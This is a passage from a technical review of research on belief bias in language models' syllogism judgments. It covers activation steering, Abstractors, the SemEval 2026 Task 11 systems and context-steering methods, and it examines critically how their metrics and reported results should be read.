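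Correct and incorrect verdicts differ in more than correctness. Suppose a model judges 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments and accepts 95 of the valid ones and 70 of the invalid ones. Valid arguments make up 76% of its correct verdicts (95 of 125) but only 7% of its incorrect ones (5 of 75), so the vector partly represents the difference between valid and invalid arguments. It also partly represents the answer the model is about to give, since the model answers "valid" in 76% of its correct verdicts and 93% of its incorrect ones (70 of 75). The first part points toward "valid" and the second toward "invalid", so the vector's overall effect depends on which part influences the later layers more.

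### What the paper's content effect measures

The general formula for the content effect compares plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. Valentino and colleagues average two other gaps:

A = |accuracy on plausible arguments − accuracy on implausible arguments|

B = ½ × (|valid-plausible − invalid-plausible| + |valid-implausible − invalid-implausible|)

content effect = ½ × (A + B)

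They describe the gaps in words. The absolute values follow *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026), which gives the formula for a close variant that Valentino and others used in a later contest.

The values are not comparable with those from the general formula. A model that accepts exactly the plausible arguments scores 100 on the general formula and 50 on this one, while a model that always answers "valid" scores 0 on the general formula and 50 on this one. Gap B measures how much better a model does on one kind of argument than on the other, and favoring either verdict is enough to make it large.

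Llama 3.2 1B's starting score of 44.0 could therefore reflect very little belief bias. A model that ignored content and accepted every valid argument and 84% of the invalid ones would have the same accuracy as Llama, 58.2%, and a content effect of 41.8.

Chance alone also produces a content effect, because absolute gaps can't cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues worked out the expected value in the contest's version for a model that is equally accurate in all four cells:

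expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

Here a is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of arguments per cell. The contest's first test set had only 191 arguments, and only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would get. By the same reasoning, an unbiased model with Gemma 2 9B's steered accuracy would score about 1.5 points on the 2025 measure with 2,400 test arguments. The printed accuracies fit a test set of 1,040 better than the stated 2,400, and with 1,040 the score would be about 2.2. Gemma's 1.9 is therefore about as low as the measure could be expected to go, and steering lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points.

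### The ratio and the choice of α

Valentino and colleagues rank their results by accuracy divided by content effect. This ratio can rise even when a model becomes less accurate. With four worked examples in the prompt, steering raised the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B while lowering its accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The ratio also rises steeply as the content effect approaches zero. Gemma 2 9B's ratio rose from 10.1 to 43.4 although its accuracy fell.

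The contest used a gentler formula, accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)), but small content effects still lower the score substantially. Kartáč and colleagues estimate that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have a content effect of about 2.3 on average on the contest's test set. That alone would reduce its combined score to less than half that of a perfect system.

For each model, Valentino and colleagues report the α with the best ratio on the test arguments and describe no separate validation set. Since α = 0 was one of the options, steering could not lower a model's reported ratio. This hardly matters for Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy rose by 15 points, but it makes small gains such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B's hard to trust.

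### A shift of criterion

Two of the models in the table, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, did best with no steering. Still, a negative α generally raised their accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α raised it on invalid ones.

A shift of the response criterion would produce this same pattern. If Llama 3.2 3B's criterion is already balanced, its accuracy of 77.8% corresponds to a d′ of 1.53. Lowering the criterion by half a unit would raise accuracy on valid arguments to 89.7% and lower it on invalid ones to 60.4%, for an average of 75.1%. Raising it by the same amount would do the reverse. Either shift would reduce the model's overall accuracy, while a model that starts with a badly placed criterion could gain a lot from a shift in the right direction.

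Such a shift leaves belief bias in place, as an invented example shows. For one reasoner, valid arguments have an average strength of 1 and invalid ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Plausible arguments gain 0.5 and implausible ones lose 0.5. The next table shows this reasoner with a threshold of −1.5, which is too lax, and with a balanced threshold of 0.

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy | Content effect, 2025 measure | Content effect, general formula |
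|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 99.9 | 97.7 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 40.9 | 18.1 |
| Balanced | 93.3 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 81.2 | 12.1 | 24.2 |

The reasoner distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well in both rows, and plausibility changes an argument's strength by the same amount. Moving the threshold still raises accuracy by 15 points and cuts the 2025 measure by 70%, which is fairly close to the pattern for Llama 3.2 1B. However, the content effect increases when calculated with the general formula.

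Steering may have moved only the criterion in Llama 3.2 1B. The accuracy and the content effect can't rule this out without the accuracies in all four cells.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued since 2010 over whether belief bias in people is only a matter of response criterion. Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people to rate their confidence in each verdict, then used the ratings to plot the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones accepted at each level of strictness. The usual comparison of acceptance rates assumes that this plot is a straight line, but theirs was curved. When they allowed for the curve, believability changed people's criterion but not their discrimination.

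Defenders of an earlier model replied that the plot is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", and that belief bias involves more than the criterion. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that Trippas and colleagues (2013) found a consistent effect on the criterion, but also an effect on accuracy under some conditions, such as with complex syllogisms or unlimited time. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) concluded that belief shifts the criterion rather than changing accuracy.

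Stephens and colleagues distinguish two effects that "criterion" can refer to. People may apply a more lenient threshold to believable arguments, or believable arguments, valid or not, may seem stronger to them. Adding a steering vector is more like the second, since it changes the activations that the verdict depends on. But raising every argument's strength by one unit produces the same verdicts as lowering the threshold by one unit, so the distinction makes no practical difference for steering.

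The human debate also suggests a better test for models. The difference between a model's logits for "valid" and "invalid" is a graded measure of confidence, so researchers can use it to draw the unsteered model's curve directly. Each value of α adds a point to the same plot. If the points lie on the curve, steering has moved only the criterion, while points above it would show better discrimination. Valentino and colleagues collected most of the necessary data in their sweep over α but did not run this analysis.

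### Choosing the sign for each argument

They also used the effect of α's sign in another way. If a negative α helps with valid arguments and a positive α helps with invalid ones, a program could always pick the helpful sign, but only if it were given the correct answer about each argument's validity in advance.

The first version adapts an existing method called conditional activation steering, or CAST. It averages the training activations for valid arguments and for invalid ones, and checks which average the new argument's activation is closer to in angle. The second, K-CAST, keeps every training activation with its true label instead of averaging them. For a new argument it proceeds as follows:

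1. Find the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.
2. Take a majority vote of their labels, with y = 1 for valid and y = −1 for invalid.
3. Set new h = h − y × α × v.

A vote for "valid" thus subtracts the vector, and a vote for "invalid" adds it.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B, content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B, content effect |
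|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8 | 17.5 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0 | 15.7 | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6 | 4.0 | 85.3 | 5.2 |

K-CAST raised Llama's accuracy by 14.8 points, which no fixed α could do. Because the direction of steering depends on the argument, the gain can't be a simple shift of criterion. But the new information comes from the vote, a classifier that uses the correct answers to the training arguments. Valentino and colleagues don't report how accurate this classifier is on its own.

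A rough calculation suggests that the vote alone would have been nearly as accurate as the steered model. Suppose Llama starts with a balanced criterion, the push always has the same size, and the vote and the model make unrelated mistakes. With a push of 1.5 units, the model would be right 98.8% of the time after a correct vote and 23.1% after a wrong one. To reach 92.6% overall, the vote would have to be right 91.8% of the time, and with any other size of push it would need to be about as accurate or more so. On these assumptions, the vote alone would provide about 14 of the 14.8 points, and the model's own judgment would add less than one.

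So the result is better evidence about what Llama's activations contain than about how Llama reasons. The activations hold enough information to sort valid from invalid arguments far more accurately than Llama's answers do. Averaging loses much of this information, as CAST's smaller gain shows, perhaps partly because validity and plausibility lie along similar directions. The training and test arguments come from the same 24 schemes, so the vote may just be matching a new argument to stored arguments of the same form with different nouns, rather than detecting validity. Testing on schemes left out of the stored set would show whether the vote works on new forms.

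### Steering toward arguments made of letters

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed vector with small neural networks called Abstractors. They paired each syllogism with a version in which letters replace the nouns, so that "All flowers need water" becomes "All X need Y". An Abstractor reads the activation for the ordinary version and predicts what the activation would be for one made of letters. The model then processes the argument a second time while the program blends in the prediction:

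new h = (1 − αₜ) × h + αₜ × prediction

The strength αₜ grows from 0 at the start of the argument to a maximum α at its last token. Here α can be at most 1, the value at which steering would completely replace the activation. Maraia and colleagues chose α using validation data. They measure belief bias by the same accuracy gap as Poddar and colleagues. A tendency to answer "valid" regardless of content doesn't affect this gap if the cells are the same size.

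The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus this gap. In English, the average score of six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0, and Mistral 7B's rose from 30.2 to 96.1. A change of criterion could not alone explain gains this large, since a score of 97 requires an accuracy of at least 97%.

But the steered models also did better than they had on the arguments made of letters, with accuracies 4% to 17% higher in relative terms. If an Abstractor only removed the content, a model's accuracy on letters should be roughly the limit. Maraia and colleagues attribute the excess to reduced noise. Another possible explanation is the training procedure, which uses only letter arguments that the model judged correctly and pulls each prediction toward one with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity. The Abstractors therefore learn from labelled answers, as the K-CAST vote does, and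 may help determine the verdict as well as remove content.

Abstractors trained only on English raised the average score from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the average rose from 52.0 to 68.4. The test arguments are machine translations of syllogisms from the same corpus, so these results show that the method works on new words, but not whether it works on new forms of argument.

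### Side effects and transfer

Valentino and colleagues measured how the fixed vector affects perplexity on ordinary text, using 2,000 web passages per language. Steering raised perplexity on English text by 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B. On Chinese text the increase for Gemma was 12.3%, more than the "few percent" the paper mentions. The Abstractors raised perplexity by up to 5% at their usual strengths. They also lowered accuracy on a multilingual exam, more on factual subjects than on reasoning ones.

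The same vectors, learned from syllogisms, were also tested on two other datasets. ProntoQA consists of true-or-false questions that require deductions from several premises, so guessing scores about 50%. Rulebreakers tests whether a model recognizes when a formally valid inference is factually unacceptable. An example might be "Anne is in Lyon or she is in France; she is not in France; so she is in Lyon." The form is valid, but anyone who knows that Lyon is in France should reject the inference.

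| Model | ProntoQA accuracy (%) | Rulebreakers accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 → 53.6 | 40.2 → 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 → 52.2 | 92.0 → 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 → 56.4 | 88.2 → 88.2 |

Valentino and colleagues say that the vectors generalize well to ProntoQA for Llama and Qwen. But all the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test and a standard error of about 2 points for each ProntoQA score. The gains of 4.0 and 2.8 points are barely distinguishable from noise, and both models still score close to chance. Gemma's score fell by 10 points, or 16.1%, which is too much to be noise and left it close to chance as well.

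The loss on Rulebreakers is easier to explain than the loss on ProntoQA, because world knowledge helps on Rulebreakers. A vector that made Gemma judge arguments by form alone should lower its score there. But the same vector should have helped on ProntoQA, where the form of the argument determines the answer, or at least done no harm. A push toward one verdict would explain both losses, since it lowers accuracy wherever Gemma's criterion for calling an argument valid was already about right.

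## Separating validity from plausibility inside the model

Valentino and colleagues steered models toward correct verdicts but didn't explain why a believable conclusion makes an argument look valid to a model. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of the activations. In the ten models they studied, the direction in the residual stream that separates "valid" from "invalid" overlaps with the one that separates "true" from "false".

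### Two overlapping directions

Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premise types. The researchers filled each combination with ten sets of related nouns, such as labradors, dogs and canines, using each set once for a plausible conclusion and once for an implausible one. Only 27 of the 64 combinations allow any valid conclusion, so about 42% of the arguments are valid. In a separate task, they gave the models 1,056 conclusions without their premises and asked whether each was true in the real world.

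The plausibility vector, computed in the same way as the validity vector, is the average activation before the answer "true" minus the average before "false". Each vector can change the model's answers on its own task. Adding the vector when the model is about to give the negative answer, or subtracting it when the model is about to give the positive one, flips almost every answer in the late layers but almost none in the early layers.

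In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in the layers where steering works well. (The paper's text gives 0.48 as the lower end.) Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the validity vector with vectors for two other classification tasks: telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and deciding whether a noun is broader or narrower than another. Those similarities were only 0.10 to 0.13 for one task and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

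The plausibility vector also flips validity judgments. In nine of the ten models, a vector from one task flipped more than 75% of the answers on the other when applied at at least one late layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped at most about half.

These flips result largely from the overlap between the validity and plausibility vectors, so they add little separate evidence. Suppose both vectors are 10 units long and have a cosine of 0.6. The average "invalid" argument is at −5 along the validity direction, the average "valid" one is at 5, and the model changes its answer at 0. Adding the plausibility vector moves an "invalid" argument by 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, from −5 to 1, so the verdict becomes "valid". A vector with a cosine of 0.12 would move it only to −3.8, and the verdict would stay "invalid".

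It is less clear what the two directions have in common. "Valid" and "true" both mean that something is right, while the comparison tasks have no such favourable answer, except perhaps "harmless". The shared part might represent approval in general. If so, it should also appear when a model judges whether a sum is correct or a sentence is grammatical, but Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't include a task of that kind.

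The plausibility vector also comes from prompts that contain a single statement and no argument. If believability biases verdicts through this vector, a believable conclusion should move the activation along it while the model judges an argument. The paper doesn't report whether this happens or how large the movement is.

### One scale instead of two answers

This account differs from the Lyon example, in which memory and context favor different answers. "Paris" and "Lyon" have separate logits, so an edit can weaken one without weakening the other. In a syllogism, the logic and the believability of the conclusion both affect the choice between "valid" and "invalid", so an edit can't remove the effect of believability by suppressing one word.

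Subtracting the plausibility vector from every argument would not help much. Like a shift in the response criterion, it would make the model output "invalid" more often without changing the difference in its answers between believable and unbelievable conclusions. To remove the bias, an edit has to differ between the two kinds of argument or make the later layers less sensitive to believability.

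If the overlap causes the bias, models with more overlap should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt. An increase of 0.1 in the cosine was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10 points, and the combinations come from only ten models, so they provide less independent evidence than 57 separate models would.

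Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the overlap comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so models are rarely trained on valid arguments with false ones.

### The task-difference vector

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two models that answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy |
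|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 60.92 | 67.50 | 98.04 | 81.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.33 | 60.92 | 90.83 | 97.06 | 86.54 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect is

½ × [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] = ½ × (39.08 + 30.54) = 34.8 points

or 0.348 in the paper's notation. For Qwen3-14B it is 21.3 points, mostly because the model rejects valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

To reduce the effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtract the averages of whole tasks:

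v = average activation over all validity prompts − average activation over all plausibility prompts

new h = h + 1.5 × v

Each average covers both positive and negative answers, so much of the direction that the two tasks share should cancel out. The remaining vector reflects whatever distinguishes judging an argument from judging a statement, including superficial differences such as the presence of two premises and the words "valid" and "invalid" in the prompt. Adding this vector moves the model further from the state in which it judges whether a statement is true.

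The next table gives the results. The content effect is average accuracy where logic and belief agree minus average accuracy where they conflict, so the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect | Accuracy, logic and belief agree | Accuracy, logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 34.8 | 99.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, steered | 82.2 | 7.2 | 85.8 | 78.6 |
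| Qwen3-14B | 86.5 | 21.3 | 97.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, steered | 96.7 | 4.3 | 98.9 | 94.6 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, steering mostly redistributed the errors. The model gained 14 points where logic and belief conflict and lost 13 where they agree.

The vector reduced the influence of believability, since a uniform shift in the response threshold can't explain this result. In the signal detection model, shifting Qwen2.5-32B's threshold by one unit in either direction would leave the content effect at 33 points or more and lower accuracy to about 76%. However, ideal thresholds, set separately for plausible and implausible conclusions, would have raised accuracy to about 90% even if the model got no better at telling valid from invalid arguments, and the steered model fell well short of that. Either it got worse at telling them apart, or it now leans toward one verdict. The paper doesn't give the four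 accuracies after steering, so it's impossible to tell which.

For Qwen3-14B, ideal thresholds would also bring accuracy to about 90%. An accuracy of 96.7% would therefore mean that steering had made the model better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

But that figure may be a mistake. It appears only in the paper's text and matches the main table's accuracy for Qwen3-14B with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The chain-of-thought figure is doubtful too. One of the four cells it averages is printed as 99.90%, but no number of correct answers out of that cell's 102 arguments gives this percentage. Changing the cell to 99.00% would reproduce the printed content effect of 0.014 but lower the average accuracy to 96.5%. An appendix gives an accuracy of 98.47% and a content effect of 0.017 for the same condition.

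The steered accuracy is possible, since twelve errors among the 384 test arguments, spread in the right way, would produce both it and the 4.3-point content effect to within rounding. But without the four accuracies, we can't confirm that Qwen3-14B's discrimination improved.

Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the steering strength of 1.5 from five values and then picked the best layer for each model. They describe no separate validation data for these choices. With 384 arguments, the content effect has a standard error of about 4 points at Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy, so a lucky choice of layer could explain a few points of the model's 28-point drop in content effect, but not most of it.

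### Chain of thought reduces the bias but not the overlap

Without chain of thought, the ten models had content effects of 6 to 42 points. With chain of thought, the effects ranged from −1 to 15 points, and accuracy was above 89% in every model. The effect fell from 41.8 to 14.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.2 to 2.1 in Gemma 3 27B. It stayed at about 6 points in Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect without chain of thought.

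Yet the overlap between the two directions did not change significantly, and the plausibility vector could still flip verdicts after the model had written out its reasoning. In the regression, chain of thought lowered the content effect by 18.8 points at the same overlap, as much as reducing the cosine by 0.34 would, so overlap alone can't determine how biased a model is.

Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this puzzle to future work. One possible explanation is that written reasoning strengthens the evidence from the premises without changing the directions. In the earlier syllogism example for context-aware decoding, believability added 1.5 to the log-odds of "valid" and the premises subtracted only 1. If the model first writes that the conclusion doesn't follow, the premises may subtract 6 instead, which brings the log-odds to −4.5. The model then answers correctly, although believability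 still adds 1.5 along the same direction.

Plots of the model's activations fit this explanation. Without reasoning, many arguments lie close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small effect of believability can change the verdict. The groups are further apart when the model reasons first, and fewer arguments lie near the boundary. But the plots cover only the last token before the answer, after the reasoning is complete, so they can't show whether believability influenced the earlier steps.

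Writing out the reasoning sometimes gives a model another opportunity to add a fact from memory. Maraia and colleagues give an example in which the premises are that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion is that no birds are cows. The argument is invalid because the premises do not rule out a bird that is also a cow. The model called it valid on the grounds that "a bird is not a mammal", which is true but is not one of the premises.

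### Letter arguments as targets

Maraia and colleagues' Abstractors take another approach, steering the model's activations toward those for arguments whose terms are letters. They act on five or six neighbouring layers around or after the middle of the network, where valid and invalid arguments of this kind are easiest to tell apart.

The target for each training argument is normally the activation from its own letter version. If the model misjudged that version, the program uses the most similar activation from a correctly judged letter argument of the same form. If there is none, it uses one that shares only the original argument's validity, so the target still represents the correct verdict but no longer the argument's logical form.

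In another experiment, Maraia and colleagues trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the answer key to choose between them. Accuracy was close to 100% in six widely used languages besides English. They conclude that the remaining errors come only from failing to recognize which arguments are valid. However, a network trained only on valid targets could push every argument toward "valid". Using the answer key to choose that network would then give a perfect score even if the network had learned nothing about logical form.

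An ordinary classifier trained to predict validity from the unsteered activations was about 95% accurate in English, not far below the steered models. The activations therefore contain most of the information needed for the correct verdict before the Abstractors change them, as the K-CAST results also suggested.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and chain of thought

The next table uses Maraia and colleagues' combined score for accuracy and belief bias. Fine-tuning here means training a small set of added weights on both ordinary and letter arguments. All scores are for English, and those in the last three columns come from the same test set, which is a third of the data.

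| Model | Unsteered | Chain of thought | Fine-tuning | Abstractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 88.1 | 94.8 |

Fine-tuning and the Abstractors performed about equally well. Fine-tuning did better on Qwen, the Abstractors did better on Mistral, and the two were almost equal on Gemma. In the other widely used languages, they differed by less than 4 points on each model. This is not surprising, since both methods learn from the correct answers to arguments of the same 24 forms. The practical advantage of the Abstractors is that a user can switch them off for other tasks, while fine-tuned weights affect every task unless the user removes them.

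Chain of thought did much worse, but the comparison may underestimate it. The models were instructed to conclude within a few sentences, and all three models in the table are old. Maraia and colleagues' table also lists a chain-of-thought score of 83.1 for the newer Qwen3-14B, although they write that they ran this comparison on only three models. Bertolazzi and colleagues' appendix results for the same model, converted to this score, are about 97, close to the Abstractors' 97.8. The test arguments differ, but a model that reasons well enough in writing may have little to gain from steering.

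Strong steering degrades the model's other abilities. At a strength close to 1, the predicted activation nearly replaces what the last few tokens had contributed at the steered layers. At strengths of 0.8 or more, perplexity on ordinary text rose by more than 10%. As strength increased, performance also fell sharply on factual exam subjects such as geography and biology, more than on formal logic and abstract algebra. We would expect this pattern from an intervention that suppresses the meanings of words, because factual questions depend on those meanings.

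Models still make mistakes about validity when letters replace the meaningful terms in an argument. Maraia and colleagues found that the unsteered models judged such arguments with 83% to 94% accuracy. Mistral 7B accepted all the valid arguments but also about 30% of the invalid ones, even though the conclusions had no content that could make them believable.

### The SemEval contest

An engineer can also replace the nouns with letters in the text itself and let a conventional program decide whether the argument is valid. Several teams did this in Task 11 of SemEval 2026, a contest on how language models can reason independently of content. Two of its four parts required systems to judge validity, one in English and one in 12 languages. The other two added irrelevant premises that systems had to identify.

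The contest used the score described earlier, accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)), with its own version of the content effect. In the parts with irrelevant premises, it replaced accuracy with the mean of accuracy and an F1 score for selecting the right premises.

The score is very sensitive to where the errors fall. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard in which two entries each made only one error in judging the validity of 191 English arguments (99.48% accuracy) but scored just 57.7. Another entry made four errors and scored 95.8, because its errors were spread almost evenly across the four cells and nearly cancelled out.

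On the same leaderboard, at least nine entries scored a perfect 100 on English validity, two on English with irrelevant premises, and three on the 12-language version without them. On the hardest part, 12 languages with irrelevant premises, the best entry scored 97.2 and the runner-up 49.5.

Muhamad and colleagues achieved two of the perfect scores. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters. For example, "Every flower needs water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" becomes "All A are B. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then identifies the sentence types and the position of the shared term, B, and looks up the combination in a table. Of the 256 possible forms, 24 are valid, but not this one. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar table and also scored 100 on English validity.

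Believability can't affect the lookup, but it can still affect the rewriting, and so can the language of the argument. An argument about dogs, poodles and canines needs three terms, but its French version used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so the premise that every dog is a canine became a tautology and the program rejected a valid argument. Muhamad and colleagues solved this kind of problem by having the model translate the structure into English first.

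Gemini hardly needed the table for English. Without it, Gemini judged 98.4% of the arguments correctly and had a content effect of 2.1. By the formula Kartáč and colleagues derived, a model with no belief bias would get about 2.0 at that accuracy. The table corrected only a handful of errors, but this raised the score from 45.7 to 100. In an initial trial without rewriting, however, the same team measured 92.1% accuracy and a content effect of 10.6, and the paper doesn't explain why the two results differ.

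One of Gemini's supposed errors is also debatable. Given the premises that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, Gemini judged the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes to be valid. Muhamad and colleagues attribute this verdict to plausibility bias. But the contest followed Aristotelian logic, which assumes that the things named in a premise exist, so the second premise alone implies the conclusion. The answer key marked the argument invalid because a syllogism's premises must share a term that is absent from the conclusion, and here the shared term, "bikes", appears in the conclusion. Kartáč and colleagues found that 6 of their system's 10 errors on the English test came from such ambiguities about which logic applied.

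### Parsing with weaker models, and without parsing

A parser makes a bigger difference for a weak model. Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to translate each sentence into a logical formula, and then gave the formulas to a theorem prover. The table shows results on 500 English arguments set aside for validation.

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect, contest measure |
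|---|---|---|
| Model judges the argument directly | 84.2 | 14.7 |
| Model writes formulas and judges them | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| Model writes formulas, prover judges them | 95.8 | 2.3 |

The formulas did not help the model when it had to judge the arguments itself. They still used the original nouns as labels, so a believable conclusion remained recognizable. But the model translated the arguments well enough for the prover to judge most of them correctly.

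An automatic solver's accuracy depends on how well the arguments are translated into logic. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, gave a solver logical structures that language models had extracted. On its own, the solver accepted only 52% of the valid arguments but rejected 98% of the invalid ones. A translation mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid, but it rarely makes an invalid one valid. The solver's content effect was 26.3 by the contest's measure, but the general formula, applied to its accuracies in the four cells, gives −2.1, which is almost no belief bias.

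In Akinfaderin and Diallo's full system, five classifiers, made from three language models and various prompts, voted on each argument, and the solver decided only those with a 3–2 vote. It overruled the majority on 30 of 960 arguments and was right on 19. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3% in cross-validation. By the general formula, the ensemble's content effect was under 1 point even without the solver, though the researchers present the gain as a correction of content bias. They also found that chain of thought doesn't always reduce the contest's content effect. For Llama 4 Maverick, adding reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt raised it from 3.8 to 10.1.

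A system can get a perfect score without a parser or a prover. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small DeBERTa classifiers and scored 100 on every part except the hardest, where they scored 37.8. They trained the English validity model on 23,524 arguments, most of which a program had generated from the 256 forms. Some contained invented words or symbols instead of real nouns. They also designed training penalties for belief bias, but the model got every English validity argument right without them.

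These classifiers show that training can remove measurable belief bias from a model on this task, but not that the model learned to reason. The generated arguments covered all the possible forms, so the classifiers may have learned the same lookup table that the other teams used.

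## Whether following a premise extends to reasoning from it

Researchers have mostly tested context-favouring methods on questions whose answers a model can copy from the prompt, unlike the syllogisms in the SemEval contest. To test whether such a method also helps a model reason from a false premise, they need questions whose answers follow from the premise but are not in the prompt.

### Writing a question that copying cannot answer

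Suppose a prompt says "Lyon is the capital of France" and asks in which city the French president's official residence stands. The premise doesn't entail "Lyon", because a country can keep its government outside its capital. The Dutch capital is Amsterdam, for example, but the government sits in The Hague. A careful reasoner could therefore accept the premise and still answer "Paris", where the residence, the Élysée Palace, is located. An answer of "Lyon" wouldn't show that a model had reasoned from the premise, since the model could have copied the only city in the prompt.

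A stricter version adds a premise and requires an answer that the prompt doesn't contain: "Suppose that the capital of France is Lyon and that the French president's official residence stands in the capital. How many letters are in the name of the city where the residence stands?" The two premises entail that the city is Lyon, so the answer is 4. A model that relies on memory will output 5, for Paris, and one that copies from the prompt will output "Lyon".

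The question also needs a control. If the prompt says only that Lyon holds a festival of lights and that the residence stands in the capital, the right answer is 5. A model that counts the letters of whatever city it has just read will answer 4 both times. (Language models sometimes miscount letters, so a researcher should first check that the model can count those in "Lyon" and "Paris".)

The earlier question about the river in the French capital requires the model to accept the premise and then recall Lyon's rivers. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies this combination of overriding one fact and retrieving another. One of its examples is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The answer, Italy, is in the prompt, so copying would be enough. The paper pairs this with a question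 that supposes New York is in Canada and again asks about the Eiffel Tower, so that copying gives the wrong answer, "Canada".

The tests on large models used yes-or-no questions about causes. The prompt stated one causal link, and GPT-4o or GPT-5 had to combine it with a memorized one. When the stated link agreed with memorized facts, the models answered at least 90% of questions correctly. When it added something new, such as that excessive rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was 60% to 75%. When it contradicted memorized facts, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples barely helped.

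Some of these errors may come from ambiguous questions. In one item, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the model must say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. A reasoner who accepts the premise could still say no, because so much rain might rot the cacti. Like the question about the president's residence, this one doesn't specify which other facts change.

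Yamin and colleagues also argue that methods that force a model to follow the context, such as COIECD or pruning attention heads, may be unsuitable for these questions, because answering them still requires some of the model's memorized facts.

### ContextFocus on questions with several steps

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, tested a steering vector on questions with one step and with several. They built it from 1,501 NQ-Swap items. For each one, they ran the model on a full prompt, which contained an instruction to answer from the context, the altered passage and the question, and then on the question alone. The vector is the average difference at the last token:

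v = average for instruction, passage and question − average for question alone

They drew the instruction from 20 paraphrases so that the vector v would not depend on a single wording. They add α × v to the residual stream at one layer for every new token of the answer. A positive α favours the context, and they set it to 2. At α = 4, more than half of the replies contained obvious repetition.

This vector is exactly the sum of two simpler ones: the change that the passage makes and the further change that the instruction makes. On NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time without steering, 67.0% with the passage vector, 64.0% with the instruction vector and 75.4% with their sum. Anand and colleagues conclude that the two work best together. But the sum may also be the longest of the three vectors, and a longer vector pushes harder at the same α. (In Lou and colleagues'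 comparison, ContextFocus gained only 7 points with this model on NQ-Swap.)

The multi-step questions come from ConFiQA, a benchmark that Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Context-DPO*. It has three parts with 6,000 questions each. The first part has single-step questions, where the passage contradicts one fact and the question asks about that fact. Questions in the other two parts chain two to four facts. One of these facts is false in the second part, and all of them are false in the third.

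One multi-step question is "What is the currency of the country of origin of Gully Boy?" The context describes this Indian film as American, and a second paragraph gives the dollar as the American currency. Bi and colleagues wrote a paragraph for every fact in a chain, so the final answer is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall it. In this example the dollar is also the only currency mentioned, so a model could find it without following the chain.

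The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that contained the context's answer. The opinion prompt attributes the context to someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Context-DPO is Bi and colleagues' fine-tuning method.

| Method | One step | Several steps, one false fact | Several steps, all facts false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 |
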